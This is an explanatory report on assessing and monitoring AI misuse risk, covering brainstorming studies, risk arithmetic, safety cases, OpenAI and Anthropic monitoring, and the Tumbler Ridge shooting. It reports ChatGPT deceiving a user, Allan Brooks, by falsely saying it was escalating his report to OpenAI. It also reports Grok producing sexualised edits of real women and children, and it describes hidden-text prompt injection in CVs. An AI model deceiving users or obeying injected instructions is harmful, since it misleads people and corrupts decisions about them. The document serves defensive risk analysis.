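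People who had used the full tool then listed 2.4 more harms on average than before, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3 more. The written guide made almost no difference. Raters did not judge the extra harms to be more likely or more severe, but their ratings were too inconsistent to be conclusive. Agreement between pairs of raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

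The tool also led more participants to begin by considering who might use the AI and for what, whereas most had previously begun with how it could fail. For example, the tool suggested that an HR department might use a filter for toxic language to screen job applicants. Participants had not expected this, and some went on to think of harms that would follow from it. The researchers measured the change in thinking straight after one session, so they could not tell how long it lasted.

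*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) studied teams instead of individuals, in ten workshops with 54 people, some with an AI assistant and some without. For a companion chatbot, teams with the assistant produced 48% more ideas, including benefits and remedies, but only 20% more risks (96 compared with 80). For a system that allocates donor kidneys, teams with the assistant listed 46 risks and teams without it listed 42.

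People more often thought of risks to society and over the long term, while the AI mostly suggested risks related to the model's capabilities. Some participants became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short. The teams generally preferred to write down their own ideas first and ask the AI when they got stuck, which seems sensible if its suggestions might narrow their thinking.

### Whether different teams find the same hazards

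The evidence suggests that two teams given the same product would produce noticeably different lists. The workers and GPT-3 found different types of harm from the same stories. Participants in the Farsight study disagreed about whether suggestions were realistic, and even about what counts as a harm. Some thought it mattered that pupils without a maths tutoring app might feel left behind, while others saw no harm where nobody had used the product.

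A company can use this variation to estimate what it has missed. Suppose two teams work separately, and one finds 12 scenarios while the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found half of all scenarios, the total is about 20. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 ÷ 6. Together the teams have found 16 different scenarios, so about 4 are still missing.

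The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Two teams of engineers from the same office will share many assumptions, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. A team of engineers and a team of former recruiters would give a better estimate and a longer list.

Most of these evaluations count harms or collect opinions about them, without checking whether the people who made the lists foresaw what later went wrong. The Google pilot comes closest because it refers to actual incidents. A longer list isn't necessarily better, since it could contain more improbable harms and still omit the one that occurs.

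Listing scenarios one at a time also makes it easy to overlook harm that builds up from many ordinary uses. Someone looking at a single low score can't tell that people returning from parental leave are doing badly at every supermarket that uses the tool. Participants in the Farsight study said the hardest part was imagining how different people would use a product, and one said that unusual cases often appear only once people work with it.

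### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok edited the pictures, some of which showed children, and posted many of them publicly.

xAI could hardly have failed to foresee this. Apps made for undressing people in photographs had existed for years. In January 2025, NIST had named sexual images of real people without their consent as a harm that AI misuse was already causing. That August, a journalist at The Verge reported that Grok's video generator had produced a topless Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. xAI's own rules prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, and a company that forbids a use has evidently thought of it.

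A short threat profile would have described this misuse. The actor is anyone with an X account, and the chain is to find a photograph, ask Grok to change it and let Grok post the result. Before release, a red team could have tried this with photographs of consenting adults. NIST warns that realistic tests for such images can be unethical, but it allows substitute tasks, and asking Grok to show a willing colleague in a swimsuit would have been enough to reveal the problem.

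Grok made misuse easier, even though other apps could already produce such images. Users had to look for those apps and then publish the result somewhere else. X combined the photographs, the editing tool and the audience in one place, so misuse took a single public message. An assessment of the image model alone could have missed this risk, which an assessment that included the social network should have caught.

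On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image features on its network to paying subscribers, but anyone who paid could still misuse them. Several days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers, a change the company could have made before release.

The images also changed EU law. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on such systems, but after the scandal the European Parliament and the Council added the one now in Article 5, which has applied since 2 December 2026. For ordinary image generators, the ban applies only if the images are "reproducible" as well as foreseeable. The reproducibility condition helps with enforcement because an authority can check it by repeating a request, whereas what a company foresaw is harder to prove. Since the ban also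 requires adequate safeguards, a provider can no longer list this kind of misuse without guarding against it.

### Who chooses the scenarios

Developers decide which scenarios to imagine, and they have reasons not to search thoroughly, because any serious scenario may delay the release or require an expensive change. A participant in the Farsight study said that developers had few incentives to think about harms, and others found thinking about them unpleasant. One at first focused on protecting the AI company and began to think about users only after working with Farsight.

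Well-intentioned people can still miss harms, because they tend to think of those that could happen to people like themselves. Another participant admitted starting from a very American point of view and not considering that a government might monitor people's phones. Even the questions by Punzi and colleagues come from researchers and bank staff, without input from applicants or civil society groups. The researchers want to include both groups in future work, and they have not yet tested the questions in practice.

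The usual remedy is to involve outsiders. For the ranking tool, these could include a trade union, an organisation for disabled people, and applicants whom a similar tool has rejected. A disabled applicant might point out that the tool penalises a long gap between jobs even when the applicant spent it in hospital. Under Recital 65 of the AI Act, providers should involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant", but each provider decides when that is.

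Outsiders have limits too, because they may not know what the product can do. A company can also choose outsiders who are likely to agree with it, or consult them after it has fixed the design. Govers and colleagues cite a review which found that confidentiality agreements generally hide how companies carry out red-teaming, so outsiders cannot tell what a company tested or left out.

NIST recommends that developers record how they selected their threat profiles and why they consider the coverage adequate. A company could also record suggestions from outside and its reason for each one it leaves out. If the union warned about unread rejections and the company left them off the list, the record would later show that the company had known about the danger.

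## Estimating and reducing the risks

Once a developer has listed the scenarios, it has to estimate how much harm each would cause so that it knows which problem to fix first. It then has to choose safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### From a scenario to a number

*CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a method for tracking AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour. For a product with many users, a developer can estimate this by multiplying four quantities:

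expected harm = people exposed × probability of the misuse or error × probability that harm follows × severity

The first three give the number of people harmed, usually per year. Severity is a weight for how badly the harm affects each person. The probability that harm follows applies only to cases where the misuse or error has already happened. For the hurried recruiter, the company therefore needs the rate of wrong rejections among applications that nobody read. The tool's overall error rate could be quite different, because recruiters mostly skip low-scoring applications.

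Suppose the ranking tool's customers receive applications from 200,000 people a year. All the numbers below are invented.

| Scenario | People exposed | Misuse or error | Harm that follows | People affected a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unread rejections | 200,000 applicants | Recruiters decide on 30% without reading | 4% of these applicants wrongly lose their chance | 2,400 |
| Hidden text | 200,000 applicants | 1% hide instructions in a CV | Half of them succeed | 1,000 |
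| Dismissals | 1,000 staff, at two customers with 500 each | Both customers rank all their staff | 4% wrongly lose their job | 40 |

In the hidden-text row, 1,000 is the number of applicants who gain unfairly. The victims are the honest applicants they displace, and assuming one victim per successful cheat is a simplification.

Unread rejections affect the most people and dismissals by far the fewest. But losing a job usually does more damage than missing an interview, so their ranking by total harm depends on how much weight the company gives a wrongful dismissal relative to a lost chance at a job.

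| Weight of a wrongful dismissal | Unread rejections | Hidden text | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 30 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Dismissals overtake hidden text when the weight reaches 25, and overtake unread rejections when it reaches 60. Choosing the weight is a value judgement, so no test of the tool can show which weight is right. The company should record its choice with its criteria for acceptable risk.

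A total can also hide who bears the harm. Suppose 10,000 of the applicants have taken parental leave, and they suffer half of the 2,400 wrongful rejections. Their risk is 12%, compared with about 0.6% for everyone else. If the errors fell evenly on all applicants, the total would be the same but the company would have no discrimination problem.

### How uncertain inputs widen the result

The figure of 2,400 is only a rough estimate. Suppose the company knows only that recruiters decide on 10% to 50% of applications without reading them, and that 1% to 10% of those applicants wrongly lose their chance. The result could then be from 200 to 10,000.

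The two inputs are unlikely to both be at their extremes. If they are independent, the company is 90% sure of each range, and their logarithms follow a bell curve (a common assumption for quantities that are multiplied together), the 90% range for the result is about 350 to 5,800. That is still too wide for the company to tell whether unread rejections affect more people than hidden text does.

The calculation shows that more research would help most with the error rate, which is the less certain input because its upper limit is ten times its lower one. The company could ask experienced recruiters to read 1,000 applications that others had decided on without reading. If they found 40 wrongful rejections, the likely range would shrink to roughly 3% to 5%.

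For rarer events, a developer has to rely more on history and expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends starting from how often similar events have happened, studying past cases, and having a specialist review every scenario. The paper also describes testing a reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he was sent, along with the reasons given for them. A company could run the same test to check whether its own reviewers read the estimates critically.

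### Marginal risk and its baseline

Some of the 2,400 wrongful rejections might have happened without the tool, since hurried recruiters also skim applications on paper. Marginal risk is the risk a product adds beyond what people could already do, or would already suffer, without it. The company calculates marginal risk by subtracting a baseline from its estimate, so the result depends heavily on which baseline it chooses.

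| Baseline | Wrongful rejections a year in the baseline | Marginal risk of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters with enough time to read everything | 500 | 1,900 |
| The same hurried recruiters without a tool | 1,800 | 600 |
| A competitor's ranking tool | 2,300 | 100 |

A company that wants to look safe will prefer the last row. The baseline risk from hidden text is close to zero, because white text has no effect on a person reading a printed CV, so almost all of the risk from hidden text is marginal.

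Marginal risk is a reasonable measure when a product makes an old problem worse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies it to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If such a model can only do what cheap tools already do, releasing it adds little risk. But the paper finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such tools.

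*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing increases in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns about baselines that include competitors' products. If every company includes the risk it expects from its rivals in its baseline, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

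A moving baseline creates a similar problem. Suppose the software company approves any new version that adds no more than 100 wrongful rejections to the previous version's total. After ten versions, it could have added 1,000 without breaking its rule. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and report that AI developers variously compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes moving baselines as especially dangerous for open-weight models, because a developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

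A fixed baseline avoids this drift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI with one in which they all use it fully. It models nine types of attack, linking the steps of each in a network of conditional probabilities. A no-AI baseline will become harder to estimate as fewer attackers work without AI, but it prevents a company from lowering its apparent risk by releasing another model.

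### Risk matrices

Instead of multiplying numbers, many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The assessor places each scenario in a cell, and the cell's colour or number gives its priority. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models accepts a matrix as one way to express an estimate. Matrices are quick to use and easy to discuss, and they do not require precise probabilities, which are not available.

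The main fault of risk matrices is that their bands discard information. Suppose a matrix has two bands for likelihood, divided at 10%, and two for severity, divided at 100 people harmed. One scenario has a 9% chance of harming 1,000 people, an expected harm of 90 people. Another has an 11% chance of harming 100 people, an expected harm of 11. Both count as severe, but the matrix ranks the second higher because it is in the higher likelihood band, although its expected harm is about an eighth of the first's.

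The result also depends on how finely the assessor divides the scenarios. If the company has 100 customers and assesses unread rejections separately for each, it gets 100 scenarios with an average of 24 victims each. All of them could fall in the mildest band, and the assessment would then not show that there are 2,400 victims in total.

According to earlier research cited by Ziosi and colleagues, scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate money. A matrix is therefore better for an initial sorting of risks than for choosing between two expensive safeguards.

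### A workbook for AI risks

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) combines a matrix with a more careful way of filling it in. Probabilistic risk assessment comes from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers estimate the chance of an accident by breaking it into a chain of events. The researchers turned the method into a spreadsheet workbook for AI developers, evaluators and regulators.

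The assessor works through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and outside connections, and of the areas of life it could affect. For each serious scenario, the assessor estimates the probability of every step, given that the earlier steps have happened. In one scenario, a thief hides text in a CV to make the ranking tool email out other people's applications. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the trick works, a 10% chance that somebody tries it within a year if it works, and a 50% chance of fraud if the thief gets the data. The chance of the whole scenario is then 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.5%.

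The assessor then records a band instead of the exact figure. The workbook has nine likelihood levels, from odds of 1 in 10 or better down to less than one in a trillion, and six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The assessor must also document the evidence, the assumptions, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong.

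When a team estimates the risks, each member first makes estimates separately. If these differ widely, the members compare their reasons and use the highest estimate that remains well justified. The summary for each part of the system shows the highest risk level found there, so that many mild scenarios do not obscure a serious one.

Using the maximum makes sense for catastrophes, but it suits the ranking tool less well. A hundred moderate risks get the same summary level as one. Some unread rejections, hidden text and dismissals are almost certain to occur each year, so all three would probably share the top likelihood band. They would also sit near the bottom of a severity scale that extends to global catastrophe, so the simple multiplication separates them better.

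Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on subjective judgement, that other assessors may not reproduce them exactly, and that forecasts of unprecedented events are hard to validate. A thorough assessment also takes time and specialists that a small company may not have. The workbook was still in early user testing in 2025, and the researchers left it to later studies to measure how consistent results are between teams. Its most useful feature may be the written reasoning, since a reader who rejects the 10% in the example can change it and see how the result changes.

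### A safety case with a deadline

A risk estimate made before release can become wrong afterwards, for instance when somebody publishes a new way round the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could plan for this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in the paper is for an imaginary AI assistant that could help inexperienced people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

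The developer has to show that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. It estimates the harm to expect each year with the assistant available and subtracts the harm to expect without it:

risk = attempts a year × damage per successful attempt × average chance of success

added risk = risk with the protected assistant − risk without any assistant

In an invented example, people make 20 attempts a year and each success causes €10 million of damage. If 1% of attempts succeed without the assistant and 1.5% succeed with it, the assistant adds €1 million a year to the risk, raising it from €2 million to €3 million.

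To estimate an attacker's chance of success when safeguards are in place, the developer pays a red team to evade the safeguards and measures how long this takes. If an attacker would need 30 days with an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards takes another 40, the attacker needs 70 days for the same chance of success. Specialists estimate how many attackers would give up before then.

The developer releases the assistant only if the added risk is below the limit, and the red team keeps attacking it after release. The developer also forecasts the risk a month ahead, pessimistically assuming that the safeguards suddenly stop working. If the forecast exceeds the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

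Clymer and colleagues checked this one-month deadline with a simulation in which a method for defeating all the safeguards suddenly became public. The risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans, so the deadline was short enough. The choice of one month was arbitrary, though, and the researchers describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Deliberately pessimistic inputs would make the calculation safer to rely on, but could also produce false alarms and burden developers needlessly.

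The argument depends on the delay, and the researchers say their approach probably would not work for harm that follows within days. Hidden text in CVs can cause harm that quickly. Suppose a video shows applicants a trick that works, and the share who use it rises from 1% to 10%. With about 16,700 applicants a month and half the attempts succeeding, the number who gain unfairly rises from about 83 a month to about 830. A company that took the full month to respond would be too late for most of the jobs advertised in that time.

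A safety case can also be too reassuring. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of, and that engineers developed the method for mature technology whose dangers they understood well.

### Design first, warnings last

Once a company knows which risks matter most, it has to choose safeguards. Product-safety standards rank these in the same order as Article 9 of the AI Act, with design first, protective measures second and information for users last. This order, known as the hierarchy of control, is preferred because a safe design tends to stay safe, whereas guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions.

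| Scenario | Design the hazard out | Add protective measures | Inform and train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread rejections | Let recruiters reject someone only from inside the application, not from the ranked list | Send a random sample of low-scoring applications to another recruiter | Explain in the manual that a low score is no reason to reject |
| Hidden text | Give the model only the text a human reader would see | Flag CVs that contain instructions to an AI | Show recruiters examples of the trick |
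| Dismissals | Accept only files that applicants submit for an open vacancy | Suspend customers who rank their own staff | Forbid this use in the contract and the manual |

The measures in the last column depend on the hurried recruiter remembering the manual when ignoring it saves the most time, so their low cost is a weak reason to start with them.

Suppose the company redesigns the screen, and the share of applications that recruiters decide on without reading falls from 30% to 15%, or from 60,000 to 30,000. At the same 4% error rate, 1,200 people wrongly lose their chance instead of 2,400. The company might report that it has halved the risk.

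The real improvement is probably smaller. Recruiters will still make some mistakes with the additional 30,000 applications they now open. If they wrongly reject 1% of these applicants, that adds 300 people and raises the residual risk to 1,500. Some recruiters may open an application only to reach the reject button, much as programmers approve an agent's commands without reading them. The company should therefore measure wrongful rejections after the change instead of counting opened files. The new screen also doesn't address hidden text or dismissals, so hidden text might now be the better target for the next safeguard.

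Designing out a hazard is harder for AI than for a machine whose blade an engineer can cover. One approach is to remove dangerous material from a model's training data. Ziosi and colleagues report emerging evidence that this can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects, but works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A developer therefore cannot assume that a measure works better just because it comes earlier in the process. The hierarchy is a sensible order for considering safeguards, but the developer still has to test each one.

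### How much risk is acceptable

Acceptability criteria are a company's rules for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough. Other industries use several kinds. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

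When a risk falls between two such limits, companies often follow a principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires them to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they were worth. European transport rules instead require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. This sets a limit of zero on marginal risk, so it has the same difficulty with baselines.

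The draft European standard prEN 18228 lets the provider set the limits. Its table of contents, reproduced by iTeh Standards, has separate clauses on criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. Separate criteria matter because a product can pass on every scenario and still do too much harm in total. The draft also has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, where adding up the number of victims is least convincing. Some risk-management methods let a company offset an increase in one risk by reducing another. But if the ranking tool treats most applicants better than recruiters did and treats parents worse, the average improvement does not help the parents.

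Suppose the company decides that the tool's unread rejections may harm no more than 0.5% of applicants, or 1,000 people a year. The original estimate of 2,400 and the estimate of 1,500 after the redesign are both well over this limit, so the company would have to add another safeguard or delay the release.

### Whether an estimate should decide the release

The first draft of NIST's misuse guidelines recommended comparing estimated risk with a threshold to decide whether to release a model. In comments on the draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (2024) argued that risk estimates are still too unreliable to settle such a decision. The ranking tool illustrates the problem, because the 90% range for its estimated risk, 350 to 5,800, includes the limit of 1,000. Two honest assessors could choose different figures from that range and reach opposite decisions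 about releasing the tool.

The researchers, who gave their own views and not GovAI's, proposed keeping risk thresholds but using them mainly to set capability thresholds, which specify the capabilities a model can reach before the developer must have adequate safeguards in place. A developer can test capabilities more reliably than it can estimate harm. Risk thresholds would also be one input to a broader decision.

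One argument for firm risk thresholds is that, without them, a company can call almost any result acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) criticises AI companies' safety policies for lacking a clearly defined risk tolerance and any quantitative or semi-quantitative assessment. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) raises the question of whether regulators should set the thresholds in advance. In American aviation, the regulator rather than the manufacturer decides how often a catastrophic failure may occur.

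Capability thresholds have weaknesses too. They provide little information about who will use a model, for what purpose, or what other protections exist. They are also poorly suited to some harms. For example, testing what the ranking tool can do would not reveal that recruiters reject people without reading their applications.

The two approaches can work together if the company converts its risk limit into something it can measure. With 200,000 applicants and an error rate of 4%, unread rejections stay within the limit of 1,000 if recruiters decide on no more than 12.5% of applications without reading them. The company can measure that share in a user trial. The error rate is still uncertain, however, and if it were 10%, the permitted share would fall to 5%. The Code of Practice requires a safety margin because of this uncertainty, and a cautious company would aim for 5% from the start.

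GovAI's researchers were writing about large general-purpose models, whose worst misuse may be rare or may never have happened. Their objection is strongest for those models, because a developer cannot test its estimate against experience without waiting for a disaster. The ranking tool handles thousands of applications a week, so its maker can check within months whether the 30% and the 4% were right. For a product like that, the company can reasonably use a numerical limit to decide whether to go ahead with a release, provided it first narrows the estimate enough to tell whether the risk is above or below the limit.

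## Detecting misuse and harm in live use

After release, a developer can compare its predictions with what people do with the product. The maker of the ranking tool could read a sample of its logs every week. A chatbot company has far more conversations than its staff could read, so it relies on software to chothe few that a person will see. The AI Act will require providers to monitor high-risk systems, while OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their chatbots largely under rules they wrote themselves.

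### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company looks for people who may be planning violence with ChatGPT's help. Software first checks what users write and how they behave, and flags possible violations. The simplest tools are blocklists and hash matching. Hash matching compares a fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal files, so it recognises only material that somebody has already identified. Classifiers, models trained to sort content into categories, can recognise new material but make more mistakes. OpenAI uses hash matching to find known images of child sexual abuse, and a classifier from the charity Thorn to find new ones.

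A trained reviewer then reads the flagged conversation in context, because a novelist, a frightened victim and a would-be attacker might all type the same sentence. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer investigation.

The company can then respond in several ways, and it announced two of the milder ones in autumn 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes warnings for people who look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes a feature that lets ChatGPT end a conversation.

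| Response | When OpenAI uses it |
|---|---|
| End the chat automatically | The conversation shows signs that the user is fixated on violence |
| Warn the user, remove the conversation and pause access for 24 hours | The user tries to find CSAM |
| Ban the user and try to block new accounts | The user seriously breaks the rules, for example by seeking help with violence |
| Alert a parent | A teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress |
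| Tell the police | The conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to other people |

Users can appeal against a ban. The parental alerts do not always work, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that found failures.

Users can also report problems, but their reports have to reach a person. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom the chatbot had convinced that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. A developer therefore needs a reporting channel outside the chat, and should test what the chatbot tells users about it. For the ranking tool, the channel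 also has to be open to applicants, who have no account.

### Patterns across conversations

Some misuse is visible only across several conversations, such as when a recruiter screens out older applicants in three harmless-looking steps over three months. A monitor that kept a record for each account could connect the steps, but it would have to store personal data for at least as long as the misuse lasted.

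Anthropic built a system called Clio to study patterns of use without staff reading individual conversations. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, a model writes a title and description for each group, and analysts see only groups that include enough different users. Because analysts do not choose the groups in advance, they can discover misuse that nobody predicted. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules.

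The company that makes the ranking tool could group the two-sentence reasons the tool gives for its scores. If a large group of reasons for low scores all mentioned a career gap, the company might discover that the tool was penalising parental leave.

In a passage quoted in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), Clio's developers acknowledge that it cannot establish what a user intended. They also warn that patterns found in one product may not hold for another, and that analysts have to trade privacy against detail. Larger groups of conversations protect users' privacy better but give analysts less detail about each user. A single person planning an attack would be hidden in a larger group of conversations about violence, so Clio is better at finding kinds of misuse than at finding dangerous individuals.

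### Why most alarms are false

False alarms make OpenAI's mental-health estimates less precise, and they become a bigger problem when the danger is rarer, because even a very accurate classifier will then mostly flag harmless people. The rates in the following example are invented. Suppose a chatbot of about ChatGPT's size has 1.2 billion weekly users, and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 12,000 people, is dangerous. If a classifier flags 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else, it will flag about 11,900 dangerous users and 1.2 million harmless ones.

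correct flags = 12,000 × 0.99 = 11,880

false flags = 1,199,988,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,200,000

share of flags that are correct = 11,880 ÷ 1,211,868 ≈ 1%

If each flag took five minutes to review, the company would need about 2,500 full-time reviewers, and 99 of every 100 people whose conversations they read would be harmless.

The company could make the classifier stricter, or add a second automated check that reads the whole conversation before a person does. In the table, the stricter classifier catches 80% of dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others. The second check keeps 90% of the first classifier's correct flags and removes 99% of its false ones.

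| Method | Dangerous users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Dangerous users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 11,880 | 1,200,000 | 1% | 120 |
| Stricter classifier | 9,600 | 120,000 | 7% | 2,400 |
| First classifier and second check | 10,692 | 12,000 | 47% | 1,308 |

With the second check, just under 50 reviewers could do the work, but the company would miss about eleven times as many dangerous users as with the first classifier alone. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a conversation that the first classifier wrongly flags, such as a realistic crime story, is likely to be hard for the second one to classify too.

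Having too few reviewers also delays decisions. If the company had 40 reviewers, about 3,500 more flags would arrive each week than they could read. After ten weeks, the backlog would take them almost two weeks to read, while new flags kept arriving. OpenAI may have a similar problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a "tiny group" cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. OpenAI's April post does not give the number of reviewers or how long a flag waits for review.

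A better classifier can reduce the review workload. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting abuse images. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one while finding about as many that show abuse. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse, but that could mean an increase from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. One early partner, fal, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.

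Common behaviour is much easier to detect reliably. Suppose recruiters decide on 30% of 200,000 applications without reading them. The ranking tool's maker has a detector that finds 90% of these decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 54,000 decisions correctly and 7,000 wrongly, so 89% of its flags would be right, even though it is less accurate than the chatbot company's classifier. Monitoring may therefore work better for everyday over-reliance than for the rare, violent misuse that attracts most attention.

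### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for graphic descriptions of gun violence. Several employees who reviewed the account were so alarmed that they urged the company's leaders to alert local officials. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account. The user opened a new one and kept using ChatGPT.

About eight months later, in February 2026, the user killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five pupils aged 12 or 13 and a teacher at the town's secondary school, and wounded more than two dozen other people. Harrison Dupré reports in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that the Wall Street Journal revealed the earlier flag some weeks afterwards. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town and said he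 was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The following week, news broke of seven new lawsuits by victims' families.

The software and the reviewers had succeeded in finding the account. The failures came afterwards, in the decision not to tell the police and in a ban that did not keep the user out. Such a ban can make detection harder, because the user's new account lacks the history that worried the reviewers.

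No one can know whether a report to the police would have prevented the murders. Officers would have received violent messages written eight months before the attack, and might not have had grounds to act on them. The case also looks clearer in hindsight than it did in June 2025, when the reviewers did not know which alarming account belonged to a future killer. There is no public figure for how many other accounts looked equally alarming that month.

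Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the shooter relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack, whereas Harrison Dupré mentions descriptions of violence but no planning.

OpenAI's April post, published four days after the apology, does not mention Tumbler Ridge. In it, OpenAI says it notifies the police when a risk is imminent and credible, even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time. The June 2025 account might not meet this standard, since few people would call an attack eight months away imminent. But Altman's apology implies that OpenAI should have reported the account, so either the company interprets "imminent" very broadly or its published standard is narrower than the one it now wants to apply.

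### Reports to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to its post of 30 October, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. That is about 15 a week, or one for every 80 million weekly users. OpenAI claims that these reports are helping to disrupt violent plots. However, Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the post does not include which countries received the reports, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

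To support its claim, OpenAI linked to two news stories. In one, the Brazilian authorities accuse a 36-year-old farmer of talking to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. That means he was detained in June, so OpenAI's report about him apparently wasn't one of the 200.

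His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, it is harder to tell whether he was writing fiction, asking for help or responding to a suggestion from the chatbot. A company that reports a user should hand over enough of the conversation to show the context, although this discloses more private material.

Anthropic also reports users to the police. Wilkins describes a case from Florida in which the company's software flagged a woman's conversation with Claude about shooting up a sheriff's office. An employee read it, and Anthropic judged the threat credible and told the police. Prosecutors charged the woman with making a written threat of violence. The sheriff said she had admitted using Claude like a diary.

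These cases show that reports can lead to arrests, but not how often the companies are right. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many reports the police considered credible, how many led nowhere, and how many violent users the companies never noticed.

### What else the companies publish

OpenAI publishes much more precise figures about child abuse. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between January and June 2026, or nearly 4,900 a week. That is about 300 times the rate of police reports about violence, partly because American law requires online services to report apparent child abuse material, whereas telling the police about possible violence is mostly a company's own choice. Another reason is that an abuse image is illegal in itself, so a reviewer does not have to predict what the user will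 do next.

The same page also reports that, in those six months, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' conversations or files, 620 requests for other data such as account details, and 28 emergency requests.

OpenAI also publishes threat reports on organised misuse. Bot Mutiny reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described banning accounts behind two influence operations. The Russian operators had set up a sham research institute in Latin America, and the Iranian operators had got nearly 100 articles published under invented names. Anthropic publishes similar reports, and in November 2025 it described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in attacks on about thirty organisations. Other developers can use such cases to write threat profiles. But the reports cover operations the companies caught, so they give no estimate of how many went unnoticed.

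Better data on violence may come in early 2027, when OpenAI has promised to publish the first of its twice-yearly Community Safety Reports. OpenAI says the report will cover how effective its safeguards are, but it has not committed to publishing the number of bans, the number of chats ended automatically or a breakdown of police reports by country. Rijo notes that this leaves OpenAI to decide which findings are meaningful enough to share.

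### Privacy and the threshold for acting

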